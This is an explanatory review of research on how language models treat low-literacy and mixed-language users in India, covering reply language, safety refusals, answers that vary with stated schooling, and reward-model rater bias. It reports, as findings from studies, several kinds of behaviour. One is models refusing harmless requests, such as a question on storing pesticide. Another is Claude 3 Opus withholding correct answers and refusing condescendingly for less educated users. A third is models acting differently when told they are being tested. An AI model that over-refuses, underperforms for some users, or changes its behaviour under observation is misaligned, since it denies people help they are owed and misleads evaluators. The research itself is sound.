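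Preference training can also reduce the problem. In the study, one model trained on 1,079 pairs of answers, each with one in the expected language and one in the other. Its success rate rose from 57% to 66% on English prompts with Korean nouns, and from 32% to 49% on English prompts with Chinese nouns, which it had not trained on. It got slightly worse when the instruction was in English and the text was in Korean. A thousand pairs is very little data, so a developer could probably do much better with more.

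Indi-RomCoM found models slipping into English, while OLA found them avoiding it. The script may be one reason, since Korean letters stand out in an English sentence, whereas romanised Hindi looks like English. It can't be the only reason, because Oh and colleagues also found models avoiding English with Indonesian, which uses Latin letters. The two studies also used different models and counted errors differently, so the direction of the error in Korean isn't a reliable guide to Hindi.

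Even a model that understood every message could reply in the wrong language for the user. Suppose Kamla usually asks in Hindi, but her son types today's question mostly in English. The best reply for her is still in Hindi. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of case with invented Korean-English and Chinese-English users. Each user had a conversation history that hinted at how well they knew their second language, for instance through requests for simpler explanations. The researchers gave the model the same mixed-language question after different histories.

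The two models tested mostly based their replies on the latest question and ignored the history. When a question had Korean grammar, the model EXAONE replied suitably to English speakers with limited Korean only 2% of the time. When the grammar was English, it replied suitably to Korean speakers with limited English 19% of the time. Its choices were almost the same for users with limited and native-level skill.

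The models were small. The researchers also took many of their questions from OLA, so the results are not fully independent of it. Their rule for which replies suit a user is imperfect too. When 25 bilingual people chose the replies they thought suited each user, 29% of their choices broke the rule. Choices agreed with the rule most often, 81% of the time, for users with limited skill in their second language. Those users are the most like Kamla, who could not follow an English answer at all.

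### Do users want mixed replies?

*Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?* (Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues, 2020) reports a Microsoft Research study in which 91 people in India chatted first with an English-only bot and then with one that mixed Hindi and English. To keep language errors out of the comparison, trained linguists rewrote an ordinary chatbot's replies by hand. People rated the mixing bots 5.28 out of 7 for conversational skill, compared with 4.46 for the English bot, and the gap was about as large for how human the bots seemed. 53% said the mixing improved their opinion of the bot, while 13% said it made their opinion worse.

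The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Everyone used the English bot first, so novelty may have helped the second one. Participants also had to be proficient in English, and their average age was about 25. Most importantly, no bot used only Hindi. For somebody like Kamla, the useful comparison is between textbook Hindi and the Hindi she speaks, which includes English words like "spray" and "urea". She might well prefer the mixed version because she knows those words, but this experiment can't show that.

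*User Perception of Code-Switching Dialog Systems* (Bawa, Choudhury and Bali, 2018) also identified three groups of users with different attitudes to mixing languages. The 2020 experiment included a bot designed to adapt to these differences. It started in English, added a little Hindi, and mixed more only if the person started mixing too. People who mixed languages themselves rated it as slightly less human than a bot that always mixed, but their ratings of it were more consistent. An assistant for low-literacy users could work the same way, provided it started in the local language and then tried English words.

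### Harmful answers and refused questions

Developers train models to refuse some requests, but a model may still give a harmful answer, such as telling someone to treat a serious illness with a home remedy. It may also refuse a harmless question, such as how to store a pesticide safely. An unnecessary refusal is worse for a low-literacy user than for someone who can easily search the web, because the low-literacy user may have nowhere else to ask.

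For IndicSafe, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote 500 prompts in English, a quarter of them harmless, and native speakers translated the prompts into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models replied to every translation, and GPT-4o classified the 60,000 replies as safe (50.5%), unsafe (18.7%), refusals (18.4%) or ambiguous (12.4%). Hindi and Marathi had more safe replies, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous replies.

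Results differed more between models than between languages. Grok-3 gave unsafe replies 1% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 20.7%. Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, gave unsafe replies 45.5% of the time, yet it also refused 61.6% of the harmless questions in Punjabi. It was bad at telling harmful questions from harmless ones.

The paper's best-known figure is that a model's replies to a prompt got the same label in every language only 12.8% of the time. This probably sounds worse than it is, because twelve labels have to match. If each one independently had an 85% chance of being the usual label for that prompt, all twelve would be the usual one only about 14% of the time. The paper also gives consistency scores of 58% to 85% for individual models, but doesn't explain how they relate to the 12.8%. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since the models' answers were partly random and GPT-4o's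 labels matched human ones only moderately well. Asking the same question several times in one language would have shown how much of it was noise.

Garg and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison with English. They gave four open models 199 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. The table shows how often each model refused under ordinary conditions, with the five Indian languages averaged.

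| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Indian languages | Harmless, English | Harmless, Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9% | 83.1% | 1.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9% | 68.4% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9% | 69.4% | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4% | 79.1% | 1.5% | 5.4% |

Gemma was simply more cautious in Indian languages, while the other three models refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. Making those three stricter or more lenient would reduce one error and increase the other. To reduce both, they need to get better at recognising harm in these languages, so the problem is at least partly a lack of ability.

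On average, the models refused 6.9% of harmless requests in Indian languages and 1.6% in English. The true gap may be smaller, because the grading model counted any reply without substantive help as a refusal, which could include muddled answers. A native Telugu speaker checked 320 of the labels in that language and disagreed with 68, in every case thinking that the model had complied.

The study mainly aimed to test whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. Telling them that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 points in Indian languages and 10.6 in English. Refusals of harmless requests in Indian languages also rose, from 6.9% to 11.3%. A safety test that a model recognises could therefore overstate how often it refuses harmful requests in daily use.

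But the notice also told the models that unsafe replies would count as failures, which is close to an instruction to refuse more. In a milder comparison that avoids this problem, saying that a safety team would review the replies raised harmful refusals by 4.6 points compared with saying that the company logged them to improve its service. Neither result measures how often models detect a test without being told.

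None of these safety prompts resembles the message that Kamla's son typed. Native speakers translated the IndicSafe prompts and were told to use a formal or neutral style unless the context called for another, while Garg and colleagues used machine translation. Both studies used each language's own script. The results give a fair idea of how models treat carefully written Tamil or Odia, but little idea of how they treat romanised Hinglish, where a model may also misread the words.

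How well models detect harm in mixed-language text remains largely unmeasured. In Indi-RomCoM, Das and colleagues report that most models scored below 50% at detecting toxic text, and conclude that models struggle to recognise harm in mixed language. But according to the paper's appendix, only the labels and explanations were mixed, not the toxic text, although one printed example does contain a mixed insult. Half the items were harmless, so guessing would get about 50% right, and models that scored lower probably lost marks for answering in the wrong format or declining to answer.

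One possible remedy is a guard model, a separate classifier that checks messages and replies for harm. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained one for ten Indian languages and report that it flagged none of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in XSTest, a standard test. Its training data came largely from Google Translate, so it too may work less well on romanised messages. And a guard model can only block messages or replies, so if the assistant refuses to tell Kamla how to store a pesticide, the guard will pass the refusal along.

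## Answers that change with the user's schooling and fluency

An assistant that understands Kamla's question may still answer it differently because of who seems to be asking. If she once mentioned that she left school at eight, the company's software may store this in a profile and add it to her later questions. On a shared phone, the stored facts may be her son's. The assistant can also pick up cues from the style of her message, such as short sentences, few technical terms and details in an odd order. A good farm adviser would use both kinds of information to choose simpler words, but would still recommend the same amount of urea.

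### Stated facts about the user

Ethan Perez and colleagues, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), put a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before each test question. They reported more wrong answers for the uneducated users and called this sandbagging, a word researchers now mostly use for a model hiding its abilities during a test. They gave no results without a biography, so a reader can't tell whether the "very uneducated" biography lowered accuracy or the "very educated" one raised it.

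*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) added that baseline and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The invented users include Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate, and Alexei, who comes from a Russian village, had little schooling and likes fishing and repairing old cars.

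All three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for less educated users. But Alexei's biography is written in broken English, so its effect could come from his stated schooling or from the style of the writing. In a follow-up, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies in very similar language, with the same hobbies, that differed only in schooling. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

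| Model and test | No biography | American, more schooling | American, less schooling | Iranian, more schooling | Iranian, less schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
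| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Only Claude 3 Opus clearly fits the paper's title. Its score on each test was about 2.4 points lower for the less educated American user than for the well-educated one. For the Iranian user, the same difference in schooling lowered its score by 11 points on TruthfulQA and more than 25 on SciQ. GPT-4's scores barely changed with these biographies but fell two to three points on SciQ with a different set of less educated users, so the wording of the biographies also mattered. Llama did worse on SciQ for the well-educated American than for the less educated one, so almost any biography seems to have been a distraction for that model. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Study*, a summary from the researchers' own institution, describes significant drops across all three models and both tests, which is a stronger claim than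 these results support.

Claude 3 Opus declined to choose an answer for 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, against 3.61% when the question came with no user biography. The rate was 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for well-educated foreigners, so neither trait raised refusals much by itself. The other two models stayed below 2% for everyone. For example, Claude refused to tell a less educated foreign user on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, but answered the same question for others.

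Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals by hand and found mocking or patronising language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% of those to highly educated ones. Some of their printed examples look more like role-play than condescension. In one, Claude replies in a rural drawl that biology wasn't a priority in "my schoolin'" and that its expertise is in car repair and whittling wood. Those are the hobbies of Jimmy, the less educated Texan. His biography began "Hello, my name is Jimmy", and the instructions didn't say that it described the user. A model playing Jimmy may get science questions wrong to stay in character, which is a different fault from giving worse answers to a user like him. Other replies do address the user, including one that correctly tells Alexei, in mock-Russian English, that the answer is a bar graph.

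Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) failed to reproduce sandbagging, in which models answer less accurately when the user seems less educated. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, they gave six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, 750 reasoning questions that they had checked for errors. Accuracy was about 0.1% higher with the "very uneducated" biographies than with the "very educated" ones. They didn't use TruthfulQA, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, so the effect may depend on questions of that kind. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) reports that on drug safety, ChatGPT-4o and a medical version of Llama were less accurate for highly educated users.

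Poole-Dayan and colleagues published their paper at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2026, but they tested models from 2024. Nobody appears to have rerun the experiment on today's leading models. Two other 2026 papers studied personalization, though neither isolated the effect of schooling. Kelley and Riedl's *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* tested nine somewhat newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with profiles that listed education among many other traits. The profiles didn't systematically make the models agree more with users' wrong answers to factual questions, but they did make the models more open to the user's position in debates. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* tested 13 models and found that profiles and stored memories worsened excessive agreement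 by an average of 61.7%.

In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3-70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B that the user was, for instance, a high school student, a PhD or a senior citizen. The models' factual accuracy varied more with education than with age, gender, race, religion or career, but the differences were modest. Across all 18 identities, Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA varied by at most 3.8%.

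Biography tests probably exaggerate what happens in ordinary use, because few people give a chatbot their biography. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's gender, race or age to seven models. Explicit statements led to larger differences between groups than names or past conversations did. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that the type of cue can also reverse the effect. In two small open models, stating that the user was Black raised refusals, whereas writing the instruction in African American English lowered them. Tests that state facts about the user are therefore unreliable for predicting how a model treats someone whose writing only suggests little schooling.

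### The style of the message

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) studies style directly, using a purpose-built set of 190,911 English prompts called FABLE. The prompts came from real Chinese-language chatbot requests for help with writing tasks, such as drafting an email. A language model translated each request into English several times, with instructions to vary the quality of its content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation) from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent). The researchers then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had another language model score the answers.

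Prompts with thinner content, weaker organisation or poorer vocabulary received answers with the same weaknesses, though the models didn't copy misspellings. This matters most for someone who asks a chatbot to write a job application because their own English is poor, since the application may have the faults they hoped to hide.

Less fluent prompts also received worse answers overall. Each step up in a single quality of the prompt went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the answer's score out of five. Answers to prompts at the top of the scale in one quality therefore scored roughly 0.12 to 0.42 points higher than answers to prompts at the bottom, compared with a gain of about 0.21 from making the model ten times larger. Mechanics had one of the larger effects, so misspellings seem to lower the quality of the answer even though they don't reappear in it.

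Content also had a large effect, but that is hardly a sign of bias, because a prompt with a low content score is vague by design and gives any model less to work with. When the team compared requests with closely matched meanings, organisation made almost no difference and better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. I trust the general trend more than the figure for any one quality, especially because the scoring model's marks correlated only moderately (0.55) with human judges' marks.

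FABLE also leaves out many of the messages that matter here. Zhou and colleagues removed mixed-language prompts and 70% of prompts under 30 tokens, so the data contain little like what Kamla's son typed. They looked only at the first reply, although a user can sometimes fix a poor answer by asking again.

Style had a much smaller effect in a study of decisions about money. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), language models rewrote 1,000 American consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles that combined different ages, places, levels of schooling and social classes. The models were told to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a third system, Jev, then decided whether each complaint deserved no action, a non-monetary remedy or money. College-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but no gap between groups exceeded 0.5 percentage points.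 Changing the relevant facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changing the style.

Individuals fared less well than these averages imply. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. For Jev, Priest attributed most of the variation to differences between rewrites and to random noise, and only an estimated 1.6% to the social styles. A complainant who was treated badly would therefore mostly have been unlucky in the wording, whatever their schooling. But the least educated style in the study represented someone with a high-school education, and Kamla has far less schooling than that.

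Both of these studies relied on synthetic rewrites. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) instead placed real people's past chatbot conversations before questions about medicine, law, benefits, politics and pay. Llama 3 and Qwen3 answered differently depending on the writer's gender, ethnicity and age, on more than half the questions in some subjects. That share is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. The past conversations differed in subject as well as style, so style alone may not explain the different answers. The study also measured only whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct.

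None of these experiments recruited low-literacy users, and all the test questions were in English. Real low-literacy users might say less than the invented ones, or leave out important details. Invented biographies that dwell on fishing and whittling could also trigger stereotypes that a real farmer's question would not.

### Why the answers might change

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest three causes but didn't test any of them. The first is that people often treat non-native speakers as less intelligent, and a model trained on what people write may reproduce this. Text prediction could also explain the mirroring in FABLE, since clumsy questions on web forums may often attract clumsy replies, and a raw model learns to continue text in the same style. The second is that raters reward agreeable answers, including ones that confirm a mistaken belief. The third is that preference training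 makes a model avoid answers that might mislead people who seem unable to judge them.

Some of Claude's refusals fit the third explanation. In one, it wrote that a question seemed outside the user's experience in a "small village" and that it didn't want to mislead them. But a model's stated reason isn't good evidence of what caused its answer. Claude also refused questions about nuclear power and the September 11 attacks for less educated users from Iran or Russia, which looks more like suspicion of those users than an attempt to protect them. Comparing models before and after preference training, as Oh and colleagues did for the language of replies, would help separate the first explanation from the other two.

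Zhang and colleagues tested whether a stated identity disturbs the model's knowledge or only its answer. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether an answer is true. In Llama 3.3-70B, the probe was right 86% to 87% of the time for every identity, while the accuracy of the model's own answers varied about three times as much in relative terms, so the model still had the information. Claude 3 Opus likewise gave correct answers to some users and withheld them from others. This pattern is closer to an alignment failure than to a missing ability, although the results don't show that raters caused it.

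### Simpler words without missing facts

Changing an answer to suit the user isn't always a fault. Chatbots' ordinary answers to patients are often too hard to read, according to *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, which compared several on questions about surgery and blood vessels. Even the easiest set of answers scored 11.53 on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs. Health educators commonly aim for six. The formula is:

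Grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

It rewards short sentences and short words but doesn't measure meaning, so an answer can also score well by leaving things out. If Kamla asks about a pesticide, "Wait two weeks before you harvest" is simpler than "observe the pre-harvest interval" and just as useful. An answer that never mentions the wait is simpler still, but could make her family ill. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers, calls this underinformative simplification, where a reply is fluent and responsive but omits or weakens key content. A low-literacy user is unlikely to notice the gap, especially when hearing the answer read aloud.

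Strong models can often simplify without getting facts wrong. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of questions about eye health, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 stayed highly accurate when researchers controlled the reading level, while a small open model did worse. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients’ Questions*, experts found no significant loss of accuracy or completeness in leaflets on retinal disease at a seventh-grade level. But the omission they noted most often was long-term monitoring, which a patient would need to know about.

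Training a model to write simply carries more risk. In *RephQA* (2025), a test of public-health answers, rewarding a model for readability made its text much easier to read but often less accurate. A reward based only on sentence and word length doesn't penalize the model for dropping a difficult fact. Simplified answers can also reflect lower expectations of the user. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) found that automated feedback to students with learning disabilities tended to ask for shorter, easier writing instead of offering substantive teaching.

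Zhang and colleagues' method, identity-robust generation, tries to separate an answer's wording from its content. It first finds stated facts about the user and uses a language model to judge whether each one affects what the answer should contain. If someone mentions being in high school and then asks which sign marks the covenant for Jewish males, the schooling is irrelevant, but "Jewish" and "males" are needed to answer the question. The method removes the irrelevant facts, generates an answer, and can then reword it for the user's level of education. If a final check finds that the rewording changed the meaning, the user gets the original answer.

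To measure the benefit, they calculated the average distance between a model's score for each identity and its mean score across all of them:

Bias = (1/n) × Σ |score for identity i − mean score|

Removing the irrelevant facts cut this bias by 57% to 89%, depending on the test. On TruthfulQA, Llama's bias fell from 0.89 points to 0.15, and its overall accuracy was about the same as when the prompt mentioned no identity. Telling models to ignore the user's identity worked less reliably, and on a test of harmful requests it increased the bias by 32%. The rewording step also produced answers at clearly different reading levels for high school students and PhDs while keeping the bias low.

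For Kamla, the relevance check would be the hard part. "I left school at eight" shouldn't change a pesticide dose, but "I can't read the label" means the answer has to include the safety instructions printed on it. The method also handles only facts the user states, so it wouldn't correct for the effect of her style on the answer.

To reduce the effect of style, Priest tried rewriting every complaint in plain, polite English before the decision. For GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the gap between education levels by 94% and kept nearly all of the model's sensitivity to facts. But it reversed two of Jev's gaps and didn't make individual decisions more stable.

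## Paid raters and reward models

Preference training may contribute to several of the faults described so far, such as overlong answers, replies in the wrong language and refusals to users who seem less educated. The raters can be responsible only if they choose different answers than users would and training makes the assistant reflect that difference.

### From a rating to a habit

A developer begins with prompts, often questions that people have already asked a chatbot. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA built a public set of about 40,000 comparisons this way. The company took prompts from two collections of real chats and had two different models answer each one. For each pair of answers, three to five raters followed written guidelines to judge which was better and by how much, and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words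 of English.

These comparisons train the reward model. It is usually a language model with a new final layer, which reads a question and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward r. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the standard version assumes that a rater's choice between answers a and b depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

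If the rewards are equal, the chance of preferring a is 50%. If a scores one point more than b, the chance is 73%, and if it scores three points more, the chance is 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer would not change these probabilities. Training gradually adjusts the reward model so that the choices the raters made become more probable under this formula.

In the last step, the developer tunes the assistant towards high-scoring answers, using a penalty to keep it close to how it wrote before. Without the penalty, it may start to produce strange text that happens to score well.

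The formula has no place for who made each choice. Suppose that two groups of raters compare a long, formal answer with a short, plain one. Group A reads the answers on laptops and prefers the long one 70% of the time. Group B listens to them on a phone and prefers the long one only 10% of the time. If A supplies 90% of the ratings, the pooled preference for the long answer is

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 10% = 64%

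This corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.64 / 0.36) = +0.58, so the reward model scores the long answer higher. If each group supplies half of the ratings, the pooled preference for the long answer is 40%, the gap is ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41, and the short answer scores higher. The order reverses when group A supplies less than two-thirds of the ratings, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

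Tuning can then exaggerate the result. If an assistant wrote both kinds of answer equally often before tuning, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is, in theory, to write the long answer with probability σ(gap / β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With a β of 0.1, the assistant would write long answers 99.7% of the time for the gap of +0.58 and less than 2% of the time for the gap of −0.41. Real training may stop well short of that point, but a 64% majority among raters can still lead the assistant to write long answers almost every time.

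The example assumes that the reward model can't distinguish the two groups' questions. The reward depends on both the question and the answer, so if farmers rated answers to farmers' questions, the model could learn to score short answers higher for those questions and long answers higher for others. But NVIDIA's raters judged answers to questions that other people had asked. Adding Kamla's question about urea to a dataset like this would only teach the reward model which reply the raters liked.

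### Who the raters are

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, relied on about 40 raters. Only 19 answered a survey about themselves, according to a comparison of early projects in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024). Of those, 14 were under 35 and one was over 54. An early Anthropic project got most of its feedback from 28 people, none of them over 54. With groups this small, a few people's tastes could have had a large influence.

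Kirk and colleagues wanted a broader group for PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with language models and rated the replies to their own questions. They recruited through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data, reports that only the British and American samples, of 300 people each, matched the national census on age, gender and ethnicity. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that everyone in PRISM was an English-speaking crowdworker and that the sample covers only one African country. That seems inconsistent with the figure of 75 countries, unless one count uses birthplace and the other residence.

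HelpSteer3 used a far larger workforce of more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. The table shows where they were and what they needed to qualify.

| Type of question | Largest groups of raters | Raters in India | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | US 57.3%, UK 16.9%, Canada 10.8% | 2.8% | None |
| Science and maths | US 58.9%, UK 17.0%, Canada 10.2% | 2.5% | Degree in the subject |
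| Coding | US 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4% | 19.9% | Work experience as a software engineer |
| Languages other than English | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0% | 0.2% | Fluency in the language |

For the general questions, 89% of raters were in richer markets (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland). For coding, India and Egypt together supplied more raters than the US, and another 8% were in the Palestinian territories and Bangladesh. But an engineer in Cairo who writes English justifications for a living probably judges an answer more like an engineer in Seattle than like Kamla, and a company could hire all its raters in Uttar Pradesh without hiring anyone like her.

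A rater's country, schooling and language each affect what they can judge. A rater who lives in India is more likely to notice that an answer recommends a product no Indian shop sells. Someone with little schooling can better tell which explanation is hard to follow, and only a person who speaks Bhojpuri can say whether an answer in Bhojpuri sounds right. HelpSteer3 covers 13 languages besides English, but none is Indian or indigenous to Africa. Wang and colleagues report nothing about raters' schooling beyond the entry requirements, but every rater had to read long answers on a screen and write in English, so a low-literacy user could not have taken part.

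### What the guidelines ask for

A rater's job is to apply the client's guidelines, so who wrote the guidelines may matter more than who applies them. NVIDIA's team wrote the guidelines for HelpSteer3. They told raters to prefer answers that lists and tables make easier to read, but this formatting doesn't help someone who is listening. They also told raters that, in most cases, how short or simple an answer is should not directly affect their choice.

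Under the guidelines, raters could also reasonably assume that the user was fluent in English, so an English reply to a Chinese question lost two points for clarity, while a Japanese reply lost four. For someone like Kamla, an English reply would be as useless as a Japanese one. Raters also had to skip any request for medical, legal or financial advice, so this collection contains no direct lessons about some of the questions that matter most to people with nobody else to ask.

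Other instructions would suit her well. Raters were to mark down answers so technical that an average adult could hardly understand them, and the guidelines note that the best reply is sometimes to ask the user a question. A company could also add to the guidelines that the user cannot read and will hear the answer. That would be much cheaper than recruiting farmers, but the raters would have to guess what a listener wants.

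It is unclear how well HelpSteer3 represents commercial practice. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process, and lists the raters' backgrounds and their effect on the models among the field's open questions. He says a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000. Many new teams avoid that cost by having a language model make the comparisons, and nobody outside the leading companies knows what share of those companies' ratings now comes from people. If a language model does most of the rating, its instructions and biases matter more than the nationality of any human rater.

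### Dialects, languages and cultures

Reward models can also score answers differently depending on the user's dialect, in ways no rater intended. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight of the models scored the answer differently, on average, between the two dialects. The differences were small, and their direction depended on the task. Answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the problem was in standard English, while answers to logic and planning problems scored slightly higher when it was in African American English.

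Even a large difference of this kind might do little harm. During preference training, the reward model compares answers to the same question. If it takes half a point off every answer to a question in dialect, the better answer still scores higher. The reward model would do harm if it scored the wrong answer higher when the question was in dialect. Yang's test can't detect this, because each problem came with only one answer.

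Yang also found that before preference training, language models had more trouble predicting African American English than standard English. So at least part of the disadvantage comes from the text the models first learned from, and using different raters would not remove that part. Yang's test of reward models on whole problems didn't cover Indian English. The test that did cover it used isolated words, and the reward models scored words found only in dialect text higher than words found only in standard text.

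A similar bias exists between languages, but it unexpectedly favors those with less text on the web, which generally get higher scores. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compared how four reward models and four general language models scored the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, while English, French, Italian and Spanish were near the bottom. The range was about half a point on a five-point scale. The researchers suspected that models give higher scores when they are less certain what a good answer looks like, but uncertainty explained only part of the effect.

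The usual test of a reward model checks only whether the better of two answers in the same language gets the higher score, so it can miss differences in scoring between languages. A model might give a good English answer 2 points and a bad one 0, and give their Hindi translations 5 and 3. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but if the developer sets a single pass mark of 2.5, the bad Hindi answer passes and the good English one fails. When the researchers set one pass mark for all languages at the middle of the scores, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, even though the models usually ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly.

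If a company therefore uses the same pass mark for Hindi and English to choose training examples or block harmful replies, the higher marks for Hindi will let more bad answers through in that language. The finding also casts doubt on using a language model's marks to compare languages. Digital Green's test, in which GPT-4o graded Telugu transcripts more favourably than Hindi ones, may be one example.

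Zhou and colleagues translated the question along with the answer, so their results don't show whether a reward model prefers English replies when the question is in Hindi. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, where they kept the question in one language and translated the reply into others. Consistency varied a lot between models, and two of those they examined favoured English. Tuning an assistant with such a model could encourage it to answer in English when it shouldn't.

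Their main test asks a reward model to pick the one culturally suitable answer out of four. Across ten languages, the best model got 76.5% right, compared with 25% for guessing. In a smaller test, the researchers changed either the cultural content of an answer or only surface features such as its phrasing. The strongest models' scores changed mainly with the content, while the weaker models' scores changed mainly with the surface features.

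These weaknesses carry over to assistants trained with these reward models. When the team tuned the same assistant with 17 reward models, those that scored higher on the cultural test produced assistants that scored higher on other cultural tests. However, the test's ten languages include none from India or sub-Saharan Africa, and the test assumes that everyone in a country, or everyone who speaks a language, shares one culture. A reward model could accurately score answers about Indian festivals and still be wrong about how an unschooled farmer wants an answer explained.

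### When ratings conflict

Hiring a few raters like Kamla might change little, because many developers treat disagreement as error. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings of each pair of answers that agreed most. If those three still differed widely, they dropped the pair, reasoning that the question was too subjective or that raters had missed something. If four raters from group A prefer the long answer and one from group B prefers the short answer, this procedure keeps three of A's ratings and discards B's. Group B would need three of the five raters to be sure its view entered the data.

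In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what such methods lose. Twenty Malaysians judged answers to 107 questions on locally sensitive subjects. Each question had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers won a majority, so a method that keeps only the most popular one would discard an answer that most of its judges accepted. One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

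The 79% figure doesn't show that different communities held different views. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 81% of questions would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The figure therefore mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers. Their written reasons are better evidence that views differed between communities.

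Losing an acceptable answer isn't always harmful, either. It makes no difference if everyone would be content with both answers, but it matters when some group can't use the winning one, as with the long answer and group B. A reward model also keeps more information than a simple vote, since it can give two good answers nearly equal scores. Chua and colleagues didn't train one, so their study can't show how much of the disagreement would have survived.

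Some disagreement among raters reflects no stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One PRISM participant gave the same exchange, in which the user says hello and the model greets them back, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers also removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, a set of ratings of how harmful various requests are. This reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

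This doesn't mean that 18.6% of the original verdicts were wrong, because the less consistent raters also tended to see less harm, and removing them raised the average by about 13 points out of 100. Part of that increase could be an artefact, since somebody who rates nearly everything at 100 will look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model. They also accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. Many ordinary comparisons are more like that than like scoring harm out of 100.

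Purely random ratings would weaken a group's influence without reversing its preference. But this can still be unfair if one group answers more randomly than another. In the invented example with equal numbers of ratings from each group, if group B finds the rating task so confusing that half of its choices are random, its recorded preference for the long answer rises from 10% to 30%. The pooled figure is then 50%, and the reward gap is zero. Group B still dislikes the long answer as much as before, but its ratings no longer outweigh group A's.

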